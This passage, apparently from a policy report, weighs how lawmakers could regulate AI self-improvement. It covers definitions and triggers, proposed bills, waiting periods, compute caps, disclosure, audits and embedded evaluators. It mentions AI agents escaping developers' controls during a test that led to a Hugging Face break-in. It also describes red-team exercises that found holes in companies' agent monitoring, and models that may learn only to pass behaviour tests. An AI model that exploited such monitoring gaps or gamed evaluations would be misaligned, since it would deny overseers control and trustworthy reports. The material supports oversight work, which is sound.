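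Under this definition, a regulator would look at how a company connects its systems over time, not at single tasks. Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), likewise asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards (Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*). But the definition sets no numerical threshold. Every frontier company already uses its models to help build better ones, which it then uses in the same way, so a strict reader could find that all of them have crossed the line. A regulator would have to rely on the word "meaningfully" to distinguish between them. On its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page, IST says it expects RSI to arrive through many small gains and acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

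Sceptics take this as a reason to leave the idea out of the law. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, and whether it would matter if the agent ran experiments and picked the best results. Without a clear and enforceable definition, Lorica is not sure what a ban would prohibit. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, is more worried about recursive self-improvement but argues that we lack clear frameworks even for thinking about where it would lead.

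Lorica's objection is very strong against a ban, because a company that can't tell whether it is breaking the law will either stop harmless work or continue and argue later that the work was legal. The objection is weaker against a duty to report, since a company in doubt can file a report and lose only a few hours if none was required. Lawmakers could also avoid the term RSI and list events that leave a record, such as an agent starting a training run that no person has approved or changing the tests its successor will have to pass. The list would soon be out of date, but a company would know whether any of the listed events had happened.

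### Three cases

The triggers give quite different results when applied to actual work. In the first case, a frontier company spends $5 billion a year on AI research and has trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. One of its engineers asks a coding agent to speed up the software that feeds data to the chips. The agent rewrites it, the engineer checks the changes, and training runs finish 10% sooner.

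In another part of the company, an agent looks for better training methods. It generates 500 ideas, tests each on a small model with 10²² operations, and chooses ten for the next large model. People see a summary at the end. An OpenAI employee described a less automated process to Axios, in which AI systems largely train new experimental models but people direct the experiments (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

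A university group with a $200,000 grant is studying self-improvement. It lets a small model write its own training data, retrain on it and repeat the cycle 20 times without human intervention. The whole project uses 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of California's threshold.

| Trigger | Coding agent speeds up the pipeline | Agent selects and runs experiments | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: a model above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, through the company's large models | Yes, but only through the large models | No |
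| Company: over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability: Anthropic's threshold | Not because of this job | Only if overall progress doubles | No |
| Activity: AI chooses the next step without human approval | No | Yes | Yes |

A compute threshold correctly covers the company, but the 500 experiments come under the law only because the company has also trained a large model. The experiments total 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the threshold even if a regulator counted them together. The faster pipeline doesn't raise that total, because it performs the same number of operations in less time.

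The company trigger covers both routine repairs and experiments without distinguishing between them. That is acceptable if the duty is to keep records or report regularly, but it would be a bad basis for requiring permission, because an engineer would need permission for a routine repair. The capability test is no better at distinguishing them, and it would apply to the experiments only after methods like these had already doubled the company's speed.

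Only the activity trigger covers the agent that selects experiments, but it also covers the university group. The students would look more alarming than Anthropic if judged only by the share of research that AI does, which is 100% for them and 26% for Anthropic. Their project also fits the AI Security Institute's description of RSI better than anything at a frontier company. It meets IST's description too if the small model really improves. Yet after the 20 cycles, their model may still be worse than one that anybody can download.

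The obvious remedy is to use two triggers together. A spending threshold would determine which companies the law covers, and the type of activity would determine which of their projects carry extra duties. The pipeline repair would then need only an ordinary record, the automated experiments would get closer attention, and the law would not cover the university. A compute threshold could remain as an alternative to the spending threshold, to cover a developer that trains a very large model on a smaller budget than lawmakers expected.

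A combination like this still leaves out the university group, even if it rents a frontier model to run its experiments. The small models would be as harmless as before, but the agent running the experiments might not be. The company that supplies the agent would be inside the perimeter and could be required to monitor such use. But if the group downloads a capable model and runs it on its own machines, no supplier would be monitoring it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They warn that strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They have more confidence in using frontier models to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

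## What could be required before a model is trained or used internally

A law that covers a company has to say what the company must do before it trains a model or lets its staff use one. The proposals range from writing a risk assessment to giving up self-improving AI altogether. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law that his own company would have to follow. It is based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI), and pacing the frontier. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to a newsletter post about the essay, *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

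"Pacing" means choosing how fast AI development goes, without necessarily stopping it. The word caught on in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They left open when to use those tools. Four months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one yet knew what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attacked things that supporters didn't want. The proposals have become more specific since then.

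### Risk assessments

Amodei's first principle would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would cover security, monitoring and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). The company would also have to tell the public about serious incidents.

This is the lightest duty because the company writes the assessment and decides what to do about it. The assessment mostly takes staff time and delays training only if the company finds something it needs to fix.

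California already requires large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model extensively in-house, so the main addition would be requiring an assessment before training starts. Because there is no model to test at that point, the company can assess only its plans, such as who will have access to the weights and which runs it will monitor. That could still be useful. An assessment that had to list every unmonitored activity would have included the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, though someone would still have had to decide that the lack of monitoring mattered.

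Of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act relies most on duties like these. Representative Jay Obernolte's original version scaled the duties to the developer's size and included risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call her version the least prescriptive of three serious bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Her version still lets the government block dangerous models and leaves stronger state laws in place.

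### Outside testing

Amodei's second principle would require government agencies, or organisations they license, to test frontier models. The bills differ on who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would require the models to meet government safety standards. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would leave the testing to independent organisations.

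The White House has begun a version of this without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditing a company takes less work than testing each model before the company's staff use it, but many of the same people would probably do both.

Who pays the testers also matters. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would prohibit paying for favorable results.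 But Industrial Bio-Test's customers got the results they wanted without such an arrangement, because a laboratory that upsets its customers may not get the next contract. An agency could reduce this pressure by collecting the fees and choosing the evaluator itself.

The main drawback of outside testing for the company is delay. If it can't use a model until the testers have finished, it has to wait for an unknown length of time, and a shortage of testers would make the wait longer. Testing itself can also be dangerous, as it was at OpenAI, so anyone who tests such a model needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

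### Power to block a model

The next step is to let the government stop a company from training or using a model. Amodei thinks the government should have this power when a model presents an unacceptable risk to the public, and should exercise it through a clear administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. The fifth principle, pacing the frontier, adds a more specific ground. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that it would mean blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

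Officials would have to judge evidence that experts can't agree on. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) expects contested decisions because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Lifland still supports giving them this power, arguing that companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

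When the government can block a model depends on what it has to prove. Anthropic's October draft would have let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Hugging Face break-in involved the last two, but it did far less damage than the draft required, and the government could hardly have shown that it was imminent when OpenAI itself did not foresee it. Under this test, officials would probably have had no power to intervene at any stage.

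Some critics found the draft too weak and others found it too broad. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model harder. The technology investor David Sacks thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both criticisms can be right, because the draft counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as a frontier model but gave the government little power over the models it covered.

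Amodei's essay, published six weeks later, goes further than the draft. Its test, "unacceptable risk," is much easier to meet than the draft's test of an imminent billion-dollar disaster. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei writes that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. But the essay doesn't commit anyone to particular wording, and the problems critics found in the draft were in its wording.

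A licence reverses the burden of proof, because the company has to show that its model is safe enough before it can go ahead. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before it released an advanced model. A model that stayed in-house would not need it. The SAFE AI Act would test models before internal use, and it would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost at once. Most of its other measures would not begin for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, 1.9 times the old one, those months would bring almost three years of earlier progress:

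18 months × 1.9 ≈ 34 months

### The waiting period

Unlike testing or blocking, a waiting period does not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. Amodei proposes that when a company finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody may use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for a fixed time. The law would set the period at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

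Suppose a company finishes model B on 1 March. Currently, its researchers could start using B to develop model C the same day. Under a rule requiring a 60-day wait, they would have to keep using the older model A for that work until 30 April. In the meantime, they could test B and look for signs of deceptive behavior before it helped design C.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security work. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period, 14 days rather than 60 to 90, to commercial pressure. Anthropic had listed on the stock market less than two weeks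 earlier.

### How much time a wait would gain

A 60-day wait does not cost 60 days of research, because the work continues with the previous model. The loss depends on how much better the new one is. Take an invented case in which each model makes research twice as fast as the one before, and building a new model takes 240 days at model A's speed. If B can start at once, it finishes C in 120 days. If the company has to wait 60 days, it gets 60 days' worth of work done with A, and B completes the other 180 in 90 days. C then takes 150 days, which is 30 days longer. As long as a model takes longer to build than the wait lasts, the rule is:

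days lost per generation = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

60 × (1 − ½) = 30 days

These losses add up, so the model after C would be 60 days late. But if each new model made research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait would add five or six days of delay per generation.

The AI Futures Project has tested the proposal with a far more detailed model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland reports the effect on two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

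| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Later milestones are delayed longer because the lost time builds up over more generations. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model, so if it is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both are wrong.

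Lifland also made assumptions that favour the policy. The wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a company's models. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain. They are most useful for comparing policies. Even the 60-to-90-day version is estimated to gain only months, whereas Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay that pacing would gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities.

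Another step that Anthropic has taken has a much smaller effect in Lifland's model. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a delay that Amodei calls "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run can start in January with better methods. But losing six weeks can still hurt a company whose American rivals are only a few months behind. The postponement also had other benefits. Anthropic says it moved more staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

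### Ways around a waiting period

A waiting period needs a starting date, which is hard to fix for an internal model that keeps changing. If the clock starts only when training ends, researchers could work for weeks with an unfinished version that is already better than anything they had before. One way to prevent this is a rolling limit, under which a company may use only models no more capable than those it had 60 days ago. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a forum post that Lifland wrote with a colleague, defines the policy this way. A rolling limit also keeps companies from avoiding the delay by improving their models in small steps.

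The exception for safety work is harder to police. Some exception is necessary, because the wait would be pointless if nobody could study the new model. But a method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and the product, and a model that fixes security holes in the training software may also make that software faster. During the wait, a company would have a strong incentive to describe its work as safety research.

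Someone also has to check that the company is waiting. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this requires knowing how the company uses its chips, since the company could otherwise run the forbidden research on unmonitored computers. If so, a waiting period needs much of the same monitoring as a limit on computing power.

A perfectly enforced waiting period would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were taking a test, which the rule would allow. A waiting period gives people time to find a flaw in a model before it helps build another model, but it does not contain the model in the meantime.

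### Caps on research compute

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that can go to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15%, with the rest going to uses such as safety research and serving customers. In their illustration of a company today, capability research takes 64% of computing power, serving customers takes 19%, and other research takes 4%.

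Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The full proposal on their website also asks for descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not classified as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and concede that they can't define the category precisely.

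They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year. The size of the effect makes sense under Cotra's assumption that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour times experiment compute. If people did all the research, cutting compute from 64% to 15% would reduce the rate to a little under half:

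√(15 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.48

If AI did all of it, the cap would reduce labour as well, because the agents run on the same chips. The rate would then fall to less than a quarter:

√(15 ÷ 64 × 15 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.23

A cap on the share of computing power a company can use for capability research would slow the company more as it automated more of its research, which is when slowing down matters most. But the cap would limit only a share of a growing total, so after slightly more than two doublings of its computing power, the company would have as much for capability research as it had before the cap.

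*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* rates caps on AI R&D compute as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and prefers combining the two. The cap would take effect immediately, while the waiting period would have more lasting benefits. If one is much easier to get through Congress, the post recommends pushing for that one.

Safety research could get more computing power from customers' share instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this option using an economic model of a single AI company. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 75%, moving enough computing power from customers to safety early on reduces it to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers either result by at most one more percentage point. This challenges Larsen and Dean,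 who would give customers more computing power than they have now. But the result depends on how effectively extra computing power produces safety, which nobody has measured.

### Bans on self-improving AI

The strictest proposal, Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core goals, containment or shutdown controls until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that a new agency would also license the training and deployment of models. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Khanna drew on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR.

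The burden of such a ban depends on where its definition of self-improvement falls between full RSI, which no company has reached, and ordinary engineering with AI. Criminal penalties would make a vague definition more harmful, because engineers would worry about their own liability as well as the company's.

The SAFE AI Act could have much the same effect without defining RSI. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. The centre could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Officials could begin with a mild requirement and tighten it as they learned more, but companies would have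 less idea of what to expect.

| Bill | Who tests or audits | What a company could not do without permission, or against an order | Limits on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Go ahead with a model that the government has blocked as dangerous | None directly |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release an advanced model | None directly |
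| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Go ahead with a model that the Commerce Secretary has halted | The government could limit growth in capability and require human oversight |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Auditors inside the company | Train or deploy a frontier model | A ban until safeguards exist and an agency approves |

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they called for shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits would apply to the finished model however the company had built it. To enforce them, regulators would have to measure intelligence above the human level, and people already struggle to agree whether today's models have crossed much lower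 thresholds.

### Lost benefits and delayed safety research

Slowing AI progress would delay any benefits it brings. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that first called for slowing down, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. It also mentions that Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If the prediction is right, even a four-month delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

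This is a serious objection to a long pause but a weaker one to the lighter duties. A waiting period leaves doctors and scientists free to use a new model from the day the company releases it, and a compute cap might even give them more access to it. They would get the next model somewhat later, but a catastrophe or a serious public backlash could delay it by far more.

Safety researchers have a similar complaint, because they need the most capable models to study and to help with their research. Amodei's waiting period exempts their work. A compute cap could hurt them more, since Larsen and Dean would count research that improves both safety and capabilities against the 15%. That prevents cheating but penalises some of the most useful safety research, such as work on making agents more dependable. A pause would deny researchers any stronger models but give them longer to understand the present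 ones.

### Competition at home

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged this, and it is the best argument for a law. If every frontier company has to wait 60 days, none of them falls behind the others by waiting. This also helps explain why Amodei made his proposal when his own company has adopted a wait of only 14 days, although a sceptic may reply that asking for a rule is much easier than following it.

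Whether the rules would entrench the largest companies depends on which duties they impose. Licences and outside tests burden small firms most, and under a low threshold like the one in Anthropic's draft, many small firms would eventually need both. A waiting period can reduce the leading company's advantage if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, because the leader has to wait while a company that is catching up does not. The leader's customers and shareholders may dislike the delay.

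### Competition with China

American law can't slow Chinese companies directly. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculate would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead if Chinese companies kept their present pace.

They might not be able to. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, adds that the lead in computing power matters more than the lead in research. American companies have about nine times as much of it as Chinese ones. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks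 makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to what Cotra's square-root rule would give if the company had 3.5 times the experiment compute and the same labour:

√3.5 ≈ 1.87

On this view, the US could give up some of its lead to work on safety and regain it later. Parrack also points out that accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose very little time. The argument is good as long as the US keeps its advantage in chips. The same delay would be much more dangerous if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

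### The view that these steps are too weak

Some of the sharpest critics want to go further. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of models before it loses control, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. Even on those generous assumptions, the policy would delay the loss of control by 84 days. He concludes that a company on course to cause a catastrophe should stop whether or not its rivals do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that obeying safety rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. But he considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful management can make superintelligence safe.

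Lifland welcomes the waiting period and would make it longer. The main disagreement with Amodei is over how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and suggests a year or two would help greatly. The AI Futures Project thinks learning to build superintelligence safely would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

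The forecasts can't settle how long the wait should be, because they estimate when AI will reach a given ability, not how long it will take to make that ability safe. If Amodei is right, a few months between generations might be enough with good testing. If the AI Futures Project is right, a 90-day wait is far too short, and the important part of Amodei's proposal is the clause that would let an agency extend it. The proposal doesn't specify what the agency would have to show before extending the wait.

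## How a regulator could see what happens inside an AI company

An agency deciding whether to lengthen a waiting period would need to know what the new model can do and how the company has been using it. The company holds almost all of that information. The agency can request it in writing or send inspectors, and it will sometimes hear from employees. Each method leaves the company some way to withhold information.

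### What a company could disclose

Written reports are the cheapest source of information for a regulator. The laws in California and New York already require summaries of the risks from internal use, but they don't specify which facts about that use to include. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose questions in four categories. The questions apply to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models, even if the company also sells it, so they would have applied to both GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's internal-only model.

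| Category | Examples of what the company would report | What the answers could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; how far internal models are ahead of public ones; how much of its in-house AI use goes to internal models | A new training run long before release; how the company divides its computing power |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without a person steering them; the share of changes to training software that a human expert reviews | Where in its research the company has found AI most useful |
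| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and logging; attempts to fool the monitors; results of tests for bad behaviour | Weak points that a thief or a misaligned model could use |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff raise concerns; planned responses to alarming behaviour | Poor internal procedures |

Charnock and colleagues would split the answers between a public report and a private one for regulators and trusted evaluators. The public report would contain high-level summaries, such as a statement that the company uses models to write training data. The private report would contain the sensitive detail, such as which training systems the models work on and with how much freedom. Some facts could appear first in the private report and become public after a short delay.

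They suggest that a company answering only four questions should say which worrying behaviours it monitors and what it would do about them, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews. The last answer is especially useful for judging research automation because it is a number that an auditor can check against the company's records.

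The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. If little had changed, a report could mostly confirm the previous one. The company would still decide what counts as significant, and frequent changes might lead it to rush the reports.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify a company's report, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written statement can be used against them later. That seems optimistic, since a report can mislead without being false. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR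 calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, "about two" would have been more informative, especially since Anthropic's own risk threshold for AI progress is a doubling.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have written a similarly accurate and unhelpful report, one that truthfully described its automated monitors but didn't mention that they did not cover the hacking tests. A reader would have had no reason to ask about those tests. A better form would require companies to list the agent activity they do not monitor.

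### Indicators of research automation

The UK AI Security Institute thinks indicators of how far AI research has been automated would help governments. Numbers tracked over time show change better than a description does. Besides measures such as how much code agents write, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert their instructions or oversight, and what share of a company's research budget goes to capital, mainly computing, instead of people.

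Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $3 billion on computing for research, so computing is 60% of the total. Two years later it still spends $2 billion on staff but $8 billion on computing, which is now 80% of the total. Agents may have taken over work that the company would otherwise have hired people to do, or its training runs may have become more expensive. Records of how researchers spend their time would help a regulator distinguish between these explanations. If staff who used to write code now spend most of the day checking what agents wrote, automation is the more likely explanation.

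A company could manipulate any one of these numbers, for example by moving an expense to another department. Manipulating all of them consistently would be harder, because payrolls, chip purchases and electricity bills leave records outside the research division. Test scores are easier to collect but may soon be uninformative. Charnock and colleagues note that the most capable models score close to the maximum on some standard tests of research ability.

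Publishing the indicators also carries a risk, because a company that sees a rival shift a large share of its computing to internal research may hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose letting companies publish rounded or relative figures and give the exact ones to a regulator in confidence.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments also interview or survey technical staff. An engineer can tell an official that reviewers have stopped reading the agents' changes, which no spending figure would show. But many employees own shares in the company, and managers could pick the most loyal ones to be interviewed. The government should choose whom to interview and keep the answers anonymous.

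### What an audit can establish

An auditor can check a company's statements without reading every record. Suppose the company reports that an expert reviewed every change to its training software, but 5% of the review records are false. If the auditor can recognise a false record by examining it closely, the chance of finding at least one among 60 chosen at random is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only one record in a thousand is false, the chance falls to about 6%:

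1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.06

A small sample can reveal widespread carelessness but is likely to miss a single serious event that somebody wants to hide. It also can't reveal work the company never logged. GLP inspectors have the same problem with studies missing from a laboratory's schedule.

Audits vary greatly in how much they prove. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed grading them on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues suggest the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second, with deeper access, as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

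Some recent work has been close to the bottom of that scale. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the company's reasoning but can't check whether the facts in the report are true.

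Auditors learn more by attacking a safeguard than by reading about it. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found holes in the monitoring system OpenAI used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the holes that affected systems in use. METR has not verified the repairs, so a regulator would want a second visit to check them.

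Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" a model's safety is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a capable model would try to escape human control. If a model does well on a test of good behaviour, its training may only have taught it to do well on the test.

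This is a strong reason not to let auditors certify that a model is safe. They could still check whether the monitors were running, who had access to the weights, and whether people reviewed the agents' work. Those are matters of record, like the ones GLP inspectors check. A regulator could start with them while scientists work on how to determine whether a model is safe.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

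An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them at other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. They could see changes that happen between quarterly reports and ask about things nobody thought to include in those reports.

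Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six members, who remain METR's employees but use equipment and workspace provided by Anthropic.

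METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment of how fast the company was improving its models. Anthropic did give it free use of AI, which METR mostly used to analyse data. The favour was modest, but the company's own models apparently helped to examine the company's figures. A regulator might prefer its evaluators to use another developer's model for this.

The terms on publication have improved. When Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review, Anthropic could veto it or remove any part, though it removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the new arrangement the company can't block METR's conclusions but can still remove sensitive information. METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether its findings depend heavily on what was removed.

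The October assessment tested these terms. Anthropic said it made the heavy redactions to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need this material to settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR over how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

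METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a regulator enforcing a compute cap would need this information, and an evaluator working at the company's invitation can't insist on getting it.

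Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An important difference is that bank supervisors work for a public authority with legal power over the bank. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to bank supervision by sending government evaluators into AI companies. A private organisation could also do the job if a law guaranteed its access and let it give the regulator a full report. The company could still ask for redactions in the public version, but they would matter less because an official would have read the original.

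The White House has encouraged similar steps without requiring them. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Amodei regards the accord as supporting steps like Anthropic's. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

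### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets. A method that makes training twice as efficient may be worth billions of dollars, and a rival could use it within weeks, which it could not do with a drug formula. Publishing the method could also speed up the progress that regulators want to control.

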